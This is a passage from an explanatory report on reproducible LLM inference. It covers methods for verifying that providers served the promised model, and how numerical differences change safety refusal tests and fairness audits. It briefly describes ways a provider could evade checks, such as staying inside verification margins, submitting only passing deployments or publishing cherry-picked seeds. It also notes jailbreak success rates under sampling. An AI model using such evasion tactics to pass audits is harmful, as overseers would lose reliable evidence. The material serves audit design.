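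*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) adds that reproducible sums help only if every other step is deterministic too, which is hard to ensure across different GPUs. Exponentials, for example, would still differ. None of these papers reports how much ReproBLAS would slow down a language model. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* proposes HEAL, which keeps each GPU's own fast kernels and reduces the error made when a kernel writes its result in 16 bits. Like FP32, HEAL makes token flips between GPUs rarer but doesn't make the bits equal.

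## Checking a provider's output by running it again

A customer who pays for access to a model sees only its replies, and has to trust that the provider ran the promised model with the promised settings. The customer, an outside auditor or the provider's own engineers can test this by running the same request on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a fault or an ordinary rounding difference.

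### Faults that passed for normal variation

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that intermittently worsened Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker answers too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the faults first looked like normal variation, and that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms.

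*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one fault that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens. As a result, some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but customers can't confirm that from the replies alone.

Kimi K2 shows the same problem across companies. Its developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights, so many vendors sell access to the same model. Moonshot AI reports in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the model's performance is inconsistent across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it, so the company released a test. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own service.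 It checks whether the model calls a tool (an outside program, such as a search engine) and what data it passes to the tool. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity.

A fault of this kind can be accidental. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes trying to match Moonshot's results by running the published weights in vLLM. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, all in the correct format, but the first attempt in vLLM was "broken". Comparing tool-call counts is a coarse check, since Moonshot's own Turbo service made 1,301 calls on the same benchmark, so two services of the same company can differ by 15 calls. To find smaller faults, a verifier has to compare individual tokens or the numbers the model computes to produce them.

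### What the provider has to record

The strictest check repeats the computation under the same conditions and compares the bits. Cankaya lists five things the provider must record to make this possible:

1. the type of GPU;
2. the exact weights, in the number format the server uses;
3. the division of work among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode;
4. the software versions, including any custom kernels;
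5. the batch size at each pass through the network.

The first four seldom change while a server is running. The fifth can change with every token, but recording it takes only one whole number per pass. If a server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, the provider must also record each request's phase and length, because these determine the shapes of the matrices.

The list covers only what affects the logits. To reproduce sampled tokens, the verifier also needs the seed, temperature and any other sampling settings. The record may need to say how much of the prompt came from a cache, since reusing a cached prefix changed the bits in most of the tests by Qin and colleagues. On a mixture-of-experts server that limits how many tokens each expert accepts, the verifier would need the neighbouring requests themselves.

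The provider can store a hash instead of every intermediate number. A hash is a short digest, like the ones Karim used to compare logits. Cankaya suggests hashing the last layer's output at the last token of a long text, because that output depends on most of the computation before it. The verifier repeats the run on the same type of GPU, or with the CPU emulator described earlier, and compares hashes.

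### How many records to check

A verifier can check a random sample instead of every record. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of records are false, each check has a 99.9% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that 3,200 checks all do so is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the verifier finds at least one false record with probability 0.96. The total number of records doesn't affect this probability, so a provider with a billion records needs no more checks than one with a million. The verifier needs many more checks when false records are rarer. If only 0.01% are false, 3,200 checks find one with probability 0.27, and it takes 32,000 to reach 0.96.

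The formula assumes that the verifier picks records at random, that the provider can't change a record after learning that the verifier will check it, and that the checks are independent. Cankaya gets the 3,200 checks from 50 batches of 64 requests each, which is fine if false records are scattered over many batches. If the provider misreported whole batches, there would be only 50 independent checks, and the chance of finding a false record would fall to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. A verifier who suspects this should check one request from each of many batches, even though repeating a request at its original batch size may take as much compute as repeating the whole batch.

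A verifier with the same type of GPU can repeat a run in about the time the original took. The amount of hardware needed to check it on CPUs is less certain. Cankaya considers requests of 6,000 tokens to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter for each token, 3,200 requests take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three large server processors could perform in a day. Imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many processors.

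That factor of ten is an estimate, and the Hawkeye simulators are much slower. Based on their time for one large matrix multiplication, the same day's work would need more than 13,000 of the Apple processors they ran on. A server processor has more cores and the code is not yet optimised, but the gap is large enough that a verifier should measure the speed of emulation before relying on it.

### A deposit that depends on equal bytes

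*EigenAI* describes a service that backs its results with money. The company that runs the model, known as the operator, puts down a deposit and loses it if a rerun contradicts its reply. The procedure has five steps:

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the GPU type, the driver version, the sampling rule and the seed.
2. The operator runs the request, encrypts it together with the reply, and publishes both with a signed receipt. The receipt contains a hash of the request and a hash of the reply.
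3. For a fixed period, anyone may challenge the result.
4. After a challenge, a committee of verifiers repeats the run. Each member does so inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it is running and hides the data from the machine's owner.
5. Each member votes on whether the two replies are equal byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds vote yes, the operator loses its deposit, and the committee's majority reply replaces the disputed one.

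Most results go unchallenged, so the service usually runs each request only once. The receipt doesn't need to record the batch size, because the service uses batch-invariant kernels.

The scheme needs bitwise equality because a committee votes on whether an operator was honest. If honest reruns could differ, the committee would have to decide how much difference to excuse, and an honest operator might lose its deposit over a rounding error. When honest reruns always match, members only have to check whether the bytes are equal. One honest member can detect a false reply, but punishing the operator takes a committee vote, so the scheme also assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the money at stake.

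Let G be what an operator gains by cheating, S the deposit and π the probability of a challenge. Cheating then brings an average of

(1 − π)G − πS,

which is negative when π is greater than G / (G + S). If an operator would gain $1 and has $999 at stake, challenging slightly more than one reply in 1,000 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. An honest operator faces the same challenges, so honest reruns must practically never disagree. In the company's own test, 10,000 runs of 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines produced no mismatch.

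### Scoring tokens instead of requiring equal bits

Vendors of an open model use different GPUs and software, so a verifier often can't copy a vendor's setup exactly. Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, allows for slight differences between an honest vendor's results and the verifier's, and measures how large they are.

The provider and the verifier use the same seed. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished reply into a trusted copy of the model, in a single prefill pass. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the text would. At each position, the verifier adds seeded Gumbel noise to the logits, as the provider's server did when it sampled the reply:

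z(v) = ℓ(v) + T · g(v).

Here ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, T is the temperature and g(v) is the noise for that token. The verifier would choose the token with the highest total, t̂. If the provider's reply has token t* at that position, the score is

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*).

The score is zero when the provider and verifier choose the same token. Suppose that at T = 1 "Queens" has a logit of 12.0 and noise of 0.30, while "New" has a logit of 11.9 and noise of 0.38. The totals are 12.30 and 12.28, so the verifier would choose "Queens". If the provider chose "New", the score is the difference, 0.02, which rounding could easily cause. If it chose "Boston", with a total of 9.10, the score is 3.20, a gap that rounding rarely causes. The verifier caps very high scores so that a few don't dominate the average, and gives the maximum score to any token that the agreed sampling settings would have excluded.

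One token's score is weak evidence, so the verifier averages scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens. To learn which averages are normal, it first scores replies from servers it knows to be honest. It then sets a threshold that only a small share of the averages from honest servers exceed, such as 1%.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with three models in vLLM, using a BF16 server on H200 GPUs as the trusted copy. They also generated replies on honest servers that used a different type or number of GPUs, or Hugging Face's software, and on servers that each had one deliberate fault. The table shows the share of tokens on which provider and verifier agreed.

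| Provider's server | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, same setup as the verifier | 99% | 100% |
| Honest, A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 95% |
| Fault: KV cache in FP8 | 97% | 96% |
| Fault: weights in 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Fault: temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 99% |
| Fault: wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The reported token match rate of over 98% holds for most honest servers, but not for the last two honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most tokens still matched even with the wrong seed, because at most positions one token is much more likely than the others. The size of the mismatches is therefore more informative than their number.

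Token-DiFR needed fewer tokens to detect the larger faults. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sample of 300 tokens from the server with 4-bit weights scored higher than an honest sample more than 99.9% of the time. With false alarms limited to 1%, detection was nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens. Detecting the FP8 cache equally well took up to 10,000 tokens.

### When mixed GPUs hide a fault

Token-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting the temperature fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B when false alarms were limited to 1%, even with 10,000 tokens. The honest A100 server agreed with the H200 verifier on 97% of tokens, while the H200 server with the wrong temperature agreed on 99%. A faulty sample of 10,000 tokens scored higher than an honest one about 77% of the time. But samples from the honest A100 server scored higher still, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed the faulty server.

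The verifier could detect the fault from a few thousand tokens when it used the same type of GPU, the same software and the same division of work as the provider. It could also detect the fault in the mixed group by using a second score, cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to each of the provider's tokens. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which raises this average. Cross-entropy is less strict than Token-DiFR because it doesn't use the seed. Many different replies have the same average, and Karvonen and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can pass a cross-entropy check more easily than a Token-DiFR check.

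They also had to decide which servers to count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they left the Hugging Face server out of the main comparison because it deviated about as much as the server with an FP8 cache. Statistics can show that two servers differ, but the customer has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

Detecting rare faults requires yet another score. In one experiment, the server ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the two most likely tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal this fault. The researchers then set all but the highest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, and with 10,000 tokens the new score perfectly distinguished faulty samples from honest ones. An average could also miss a fault like Anthropic's, which lay in the choice of tokens, if it affected few tokens, so a provider that monitors its own servers should track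 several scores.

A customer can run a simpler version of this check today on any open model. At temperature zero the noise disappears from the formula, so the two sides don't need to share a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's score fell between the scores of the researchers' own BF16 server and their server with an FP8 cache, consistent with what Groq advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to FP8, also as advertised.

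The other three scored higher. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for turning a conversation into a prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score is therefore evidence of a different setup, but not necessarily worse weights. The test used only greedy decoding, so it can't show how a company handles requests at other temperatures.

### Comparing the numbers inside the network

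When both sides choose the same token, Token-DiFR learns nothing about how close their logits were. Activation-DiFR, from the same researchers, compares the numbers that pass between the model's layers. There are over 4,000 of these per token in a typical model, too many to send. The provider therefore multiplies the vector a by a random matrix P, which both sides derive from a shared seed, and sends the few numbers that result. The verifier does the same with its own vector â and computes the distance

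d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so d is small when the original vectors are close. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights as accurately as Token-DiFR did with 300.

TOPLOC is an earlier method with the same purpose. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the provider sends the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden layer, packed into a polynomial. In their tests, TOPLOC needed more data than Activation-DiFR to reach the same accuracy. In the hardest case, an FP8 cache on an A100 with a verifier on an H200, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

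Both methods require the provider to change its software, and neither checks the sampling. They show that the model produces these numbers when given the text, but not that the model wrote the text, so a server with the wrong seed or temperature passes. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using Activation-DiFR together with Token-DiFR when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

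All of these checks require the model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on most commercial models. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a provider to prove its honesty without revealing the model. It targets three kinds of cheating: using a cheaper model, using a coarser number format, and charging for more tokens than the model produced. Customers can't detect this overcharging themselves if the provider bills for reasoning tokens that it hides from them.

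The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model, so it can't swap the model later. For every reply, it stores the logits behind each choice of token or expert, about 1 KB per token, and sends the customer a hash of them. The auditor sends ordinary requests and asks for proof only after the replies arrive. The provider then recomputes the reply in FP32, making the same choices as the original run, and proves how far the stored logits are from the recomputed ones. The auditor sees only the distribution of these distances.

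The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. On LLaMA3-70B, it exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for an honest BF16 server, at 1.7% for an FP8 server and at 11% when a smaller model had written the reply. A single reply is less conclusive. With a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms below an estimated one in 100,000, the auditor detected only 1.3% to 10.3% of FP8 replies, depending on the model and the task. The experiments used too few requests to observe false alarms that rare, so Guo and colleagues extrapolated the rate from the shape of the distribution.

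Storing the logits and sending the hashes reduced the server's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The "proof" in these experiments was a run inside a trusted execution environment on a CPU, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker. This run took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, which is practical if the provider has to prove only a few thousand replies a day. A provider could also serve every request inside such an environment on the GPU. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown at about 20% on an H100, but note that only certain NVIDIA hardware supports this method.

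A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip by proving mathematically that a computation produced a given result, while revealing nothing else about secret inputs such as the weights. These proofs are very slow to produce in the published work that Karvonen and colleagues survey. One system from 2025 took 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. Another, zkLLM from 2024, took 986 seconds to commit to the data and 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs. This estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, which may be too pessimistic because one prefill pass covers all positions of a finished text.

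Such proofs also depend on determinism, because they apply to functions with exactly one correct output for each input. Guo and colleagues point out that existing systems therefore use integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on GPUs. A provider would have to serve the integer version of its model for the proof to apply to what customers receive.

### Exact or approximate

Exact checks need far fewer samples than tests that miss most bad replies. Suppose a provider uses FP8 instead of BF16 for 10% of its replies. Comparing hashes would detect almost every such reply checked, so 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (0.9²⁹ is about 0.05). For the same case, Guo and colleagues calculate that a test that detects only 1% of bad replies and never flags an honest one needs about 3,000 checks.

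With an exact check, an inspected party also can't blame a discrepancy on rounding, as it could with an approximate one. This matters in the case Cankaya considers, an agreement between rival countries to limit AI development, where a party might break the rules if it expected to get away with it. A mismatch could still have an innocent cause, such as faulty memory or an incomplete record of the cache, so it is a reason to investigate and not yet proof of cheating.

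For an exact check, the provider has to reveal its hardware, software versions and batch sizes, and the verifier needs the weights. A company may regard all of these as trade secrets. The provider also has to know exactly what ran, which is hard on a service that spans several hardware platforms. Karvonen and colleagues agree that checking becomes simple when hardware and software are fixed and the kernels are batch-invariant, but they expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real deployments mix GPU types and custom kernels. A statistical check is the practical choice for checking the vendors of Kimi K2, whose faults were probably mistakes.

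A check by rerunning has to allow a margin for differences that arise even when the provider is honest, and a dishonest provider could stay inside that margin. More samples don't always help. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, compared answers by their meaning and found that a fixed threshold accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers even with five reruns each. Repetition made the measured distance more precise, but the fabricated answers were within the threshold. The only remedy is a narrower margin, which a verifier can get by matching the provider's GPU type and software as closely as possible.

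Batch-invariant kernels make the exact check easier, because the provider no longer has to record the batch size. But with ordinary kernels, a verifier may notice from the last bits of a result that the provider processed more requests than it reported. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence, because they produce the same bits at any batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require providers to use kernels that are not batch-invariant, so that the batch size still affects the output. The evidence would be incomplete, because different batch sizes sometimes produce the same bits, especially in prefill with long texts.

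## Using repeatable runs in safety tests and audits

Safety testers and auditors use a model's outputs to reach verdicts, such as "refuses harmful requests" or "selects men and women at similar rates". A small numerical difference can change a verdict only if the result is close to the passing threshold. Two 2026 studies, one of refusals and one of fairness audits, measured how often running a model differently changes the verdict.

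### Refusals that change with the batch

A refusal often depends on the first few tokens of a reply. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of the 91 refusals that a Qwen2.5 model gave under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I". A change to one of these opening tokens could turn a refusal into an answer.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for such changes at temperature zero. The method gives a model the same prompt under different batch conditions and compares the labels given to the replies. Some prompts test safety, using harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and questions that probe for bias. Others test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, to check whether batching affects safety more than ordinary answers. The work consists of four studies.

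| Study | What it varied | Size | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local test | Mainly batch size, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | 31,410 scored replies | 0.51% on safety prompts, 0.14% on the others |
| More models | Batch size, on 15 models | 127,224 records | 0% to 2.39% on safety prompts, depending on the model |
| Neighbours | The other requests in a batch of eight | 14,250 records | No overall effect detected |
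| Kernels | Standard or batch-invariant kernels | 55 preselected prompts | 22 with standard kernels, none with batch-invariant ones |

The 0.51% is too high, because a program assigned the labels and sometimes mistook a reworded refusal for a change of behaviour. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed replies and found only 17 real changes of behaviour, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. No second person checked this review. Changes this rare hardly affect an average score, but if a test allows no harmful replies, one prompt can decide whether the model passes.

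In tests of 15 models, batching no longer changed safety labels more often than other labels. On safety prompts, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The best predictor of how often a model switched between the two was how often its text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91 across the models. A tester can therefore screen a model by counting changed texts, without judging whether any of them are harmful.

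The study of neighbours is weaker evidence. Of the 31 label changes, 28 were in the unsafe direction. But the study could reliably detect an overall effect only if it was at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the local test. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the intended requests had shared a batch.

### Why 22 of 55 is not a general rate

For the kernel study, Kadadekar picked 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the local test and reran them on an H100. With vLLM's standard kernels, 25 texts and 22 labels changed, but with batch-invariant mode on, none did.

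The 22 changes amount to 40% of the prompts, but only because Kadadekar chose prompts whose results were likely to change. The 40% figure shows that many of the changes recur, and the comparison with zero shows that they depend on kernels whose output depends on the batch. Estimating how often refusals change in general requires prompts chosen without looking at the results, as in the local test.

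The zero is in one respect more reliable than the 22, because any consistent scorer gives identical texts identical labels, whereas some of the 22 may again be reworded refusals. Zero out of 55 would still be statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 5% on prompts like these. The stronger reason to expect no changes is that the kernels add the numbers in the same order in every batch.

Batch-invariant kernels make a model give the same reply to a borderline prompt every time, but that reply may be the harmful one. A prompt that gets a harmful reply in some batches and a safe one in others reveals a weakness in the model's training, and fixing the kernels only hides it. A list of such prompts is therefore worth keeping even after the server becomes deterministic.

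### Fairness audits with different arithmetic

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, studied audits of models that make decisions about people. They call the full description of a model's arithmetic an execution contract. It fixes the number format and rounding of every operation's inputs, the precision of each product, the width and order of the additions, and the format of the output. (The word "contract" has no legal meaning here.) The decision on a record x under contract c is

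f_c(x) = 1 if s_c(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where s_c(x) is the score and t is a threshold fixed in advance. If the contract changes the score by δ, the decision can change only if the original score was within |δ| of the threshold. This is the same condition as for a token flip, with the distance to the threshold in place of the logit gap.

Zhang and Chu used public records on income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, read each record as text and answered with one of two words. Its score came from the difference between the logits of those words. Each contract produced 204,204 decisions, which they compared with reference decisions made in FP64, a 64-bit format.

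| Arithmetic | GPU | Decisions changed | GPU-hours per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | H100 | 0 | 12.17 |
| TF32 | H100 | 41 | 2.81 |
| TF32 | RTX 4090 | 39 | 9.71 |
| BF16 in Hugging Face's software | H100 | 586 | 1.61 |
| BF16 in vLLM | H100 | 448 | 3.71 |
| FP8 in vLLM | H100 | 3,654 | 3.55 |

Strict FP32 also changed nothing on the RTX 4090 and on an AMD GPU. TF32 affected about the same number of people on both NVIDIA GPUs, but the reported overlap implies that only about 22 people were affected on both. A person close to the threshold might therefore get a different decision depending on which GPU the operator rented.

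These changes seldom affected the audit's conclusions. Zhang and Chu checked several kinds of verdict, including whether the gap between groups stayed below 0.05 and how the models ranked. Changing the arithmetic but not the stored weights altered none of the 228 verdicts on Qwen3-4B and the study's smaller non-language models. In a later analysis that weighted the census records to represent the population, TF32 raised one gap above the limit, from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one GPU and 0.0503 on the other.

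Switching to BF16, FP8 or 8-bit weights changed 25 of the 228 verdicts. Such a switch may also round the weights or bring in different kernels, so the changes can't be attributed to the order of addition alone. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule. US regulators use this rule to flag possible hiring discrimination when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.

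The pass-fail verdicts that changed were uncertain to begin with. Because an audit uses a limited sample of people, each measured gap has a margin of error. In 17 cases that margin included the 0.05 limit, and six of those verdicts changed, while none of the other 43 did. Zhang and Chu made this comparison after seeing the results, and they found an exception when they tried another threshold. The margin of error can therefore help auditors decide which verdicts to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest will stay the same.

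### A server that repeats exactly and still disagrees

The clearest example is Zhang and Chu's audit of a larger model, Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. They used the model to predict from census records whether people had a job, and compared the results for men and women. Serving the model in FP8 with vLLM gave identical bits on every run, so it would have passed a repeatability test, but the audit's outcome differed from the one in strict FP32.

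| | Strict FP32 | FP8 in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people selected | 45% | 54% |
| Gap in selection rates (limit 0.05) | 0.0567, fails | 0.0417, passes |
| Gap in error rates (limit 0.05) | 0.0515, fails | 0.0394, passes |

The selection gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. The other gap is the difference in their rates of correct positive predictions or the difference in their rates of incorrect positive predictions, whichever is larger.

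FP8 raised the scores, so about 1,900 more of the 20,000 people passed the threshold, but it did not make the model fairer. When Zhang and Chu moved the threshold so that FP8 selected as many people as FP32 had, the selection gap was 0.0541 and the model failed that test again. BF16 in vLLM was slightly less repeatable, as four employment decisions changed in a third run, but its 46% selection rate was much closer to the FP32 result.

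A deterministic server reproduces whatever its settings produce, including the effects of a number format that someone chose to save memory. A company could even try several deployments and submit the one that passes. An auditor who repeated the run would get the same passing result, bit for bit. Zhang and Chu therefore want the auditor to choose the deployments before any scoring and to report the range of the results,

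I(M) = [lowest M, highest M],

where M is the audited quantity, such as the selection gap, and the range covers every run of every chosen deployment. In the employment audit it runs from 0.0417 to 0.0567. Because 0.05 lies inside that range, the verdict depends on the deployment.

Similarly, for refusals, Kadadekar advises checking the effect of compressed number formats first, because they change behaviour much more than batching does, and then testing batching on the model, batch setting and kernels that will serve users. Even if both are repeatable, a test server running in BF16 provides only weak evidence about a public service running in FP8.

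### What official rules ask for

Official rules often call for reproducible evaluations but give little detail about the arithmetic. Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk".

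*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes reproducibility in its quality standard for evaluations, and defines it as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and evaluation conditions. A provider can demonstrate it by, for example, giving the EU's AI Office adequate documentation of the "computational environment". The definitions don't mention number formats, kernels or batch sizes, so one provider could document all of these while another lists only the GPU and the name of the serving program.

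The same glossary suggests repeating evaluations "under different conditions and in different environments" to show that a result is sound. This goes beyond determinism, since a thorough evaluator would need to compare several deployments. The code does not specify which conditions to use.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST has begun to write voluntary guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to making these evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST proposes statistical models for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and illustrates them with 22 language models. The statistical models help to judge whether a score would be similar on other questions, but scores from one deployment can't show what scores another deployment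 would have produced.

Zhang and Chu found no mention of numerical precision in three other sets of US rules. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools require a bias audit, but readers of the published summary can't tell which arithmetic produced figures such as selection rates. The other two are the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on the models that banks use and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on planned changes to medical devices with AI. The FDA guidance does count new hardware as a change, so a reviewer would be more likely to notice a device's software moving to another GPU than switching from BF16 to FP8 on the same one.

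### The objection that one answer hides rare harm

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference makes safety tests misleading. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and greedy decoding produces only one of them. Suppose each randomly sampled reply to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful. If a user sends the prompt 16 times, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The greedy reply may still be harmless, in which case a test with greedy decoding records no risk.

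*Stochastic CHAOS* compares greedy decoding with eight random samples per prompt on seven models. The share of attacks that succeed rises from 6% with greedy decoding to 32% with eight samples for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3% to 28% for a DeepSeek reasoning model. The models that look safest under greedy decoding have the largest share of hidden risk. However, the table's caption attributes the pattern to "our simulations", so the figures illustrate the paper's argument but are poor evidence of how real models behave.

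The paper makes a similar case about reasoning. On three sets of problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rises from 67% with greedy decoding to 82% with 16 samples. The caption calls these values "simulated" too. The comparison is also uneven, because the 16-sample score counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is right, even though a user who doesn't know the correct answer can't pick it out.

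*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) provides better evidence for the objection. The study tested several models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, all but one of the models gave harmful replies to at most five of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request at temperature 1.0, between 6 and 60 times as many requests produced at least one harmful reply.

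*Refusal-Gated Decoding* seems to contradict this. It tested prompts that models had answered harmlessly, rather than refused, under greedy decoding. Even at temperature 2.0, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the sampled replies were harmful. Its conclusion that the risk is low holds for a user who asks once. If every prompt had a 1% risk per reply, a user who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. The test also excluded prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, and sampling might turn some of those refusals into compliance.

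Temperature zero doesn't remove the problem either. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of replies at that setting. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts with different seeds and reported that 7.8% received different safety labels across runs at temperature zero, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Seeds have no effect under greedy decoding, so the 7.8% probably comes from the server's arithmetic or from inconsistent labelling. This rate is far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the studies used different models, prompts and labels.

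*Stochastic CHAOS* also rightly warns that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has found it. But random sampling is a weak defence. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker needs 100 tries on average, which a program can make in minutes.

### Many seeds, each repeatable

The objection applies to tests that use one reply per prompt. A tester can instead run each prompt on a deterministic server with seeds 1 to 1,000, at the temperature the public service uses, then count the harmful replies and record their seeds. The count estimates the risk as well as ordinary sampling would. Anyone with the same deployment can then reproduce any of these replies exactly, for example to check whether it is harmful.

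*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't changed anything by accident. It objects to determinism as the normal way to deploy and evaluate models. Seeded sampling keeps the variety that the paper aims to measure, so the disagreement is mostly about greedy decoding, not kernels.

Seeded samples do not always repeat. They did in the tests of the tree-based kernels and CoRun, but in SGLang's deterministic mode, another request's sampling settings could change them. Testers should therefore give all requests in a batch the same kind of sampling, and repeat part of the test under a different load before relying on the seeds.

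The number of seeds limits what a clean result can show. If none of k independent samples is harmful, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that q is below

1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k for large k.

If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 17% with 16 independent samples, 1% with 300, and 0.03% with 10,000. Sixteen runs with the same seed count as only one sample.

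The choice of seeds can also bias a test. A provider could run 10,000 seeds in private and publish the 100 that produced no harmful reply. An auditor could reproduce all 100. To prevent this bias, the auditor should draw the seeds at random after the provider has fixed the model, for the same reason that the auditor should choose the deployments.

### Replaying an agent's run

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the program that runs the tools and assembles the model's prompts, and the sandbox is the closed-off computer in which the agent works. According to the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, tests of agents raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes.

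A deterministic model doesn't make the whole loop deterministic. Let hₜ be everything the model has read and written before step t. The model's action aₜ and the tool's output oₜ are then

aₜ = F(hₜ, s; M, D; B) and oₜ = E(aₜ, wₜ).

Here F is the function for a served request, E is the tool, and wₜ is the state of the world at that moment, including the clock, the files and the websites. Both aₜ and oₜ become part of hₜ₊₁. Batch invariance removes B but has no effect on wₜ. If a search engine returns its results in a different order at step 3, the model has a different input at step 4, and its next action may differ even if rounding is identical.

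To replay a run, the scaffold must return the recorded outputs instead of calling the tools again. Suppose an agent reads the date, downloads a price list and writes a report. A faithful replay needs the original date, price list and any error messages. If the agent called two tools at once, the replay also needs the order in which the results arrived. Time limits matter too, because a download that took 29 seconds in the original run might exceed a 30-second limit in the next. The record should also contain the exact tokens sent to the model at each step, since the scaffold may shorten or summarise a long history.

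Using recorded tool outputs also makes a replay safe, because calling the tools again would repeat actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The recording is useful only while the agent repeats the recorded actions. If the replayed model requests a different web page at step 12, the recording contains no response for it, and the replay has to stop. If the replay was meant to check the log, that mismatch is the finding, and the tester can compare the two sets of logits at step 12 to see whether a near-tie explains it. Even if each step independently has a 99% chance of matching, a 40-step run matches completely only 67% of the time.

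A replay tests whether the recorded model could have produced the recorded actions. It can't show what the agent would do if a website were down or a file were missing. To find that out, the tester has to run the agent many times in a live sandbox, starting from the same saved state each time and varying the seeds and conditions.

### What a test report should record

Zhang and Chu propose a checklist for fairness audits, and most of it also applies to safety tests. The table combines it with requirements for refusal tests, seeded sampling and agents.

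| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The pass-fail rule, the groups or harms it covers, and the deployments to compare, all fixed before scoring |
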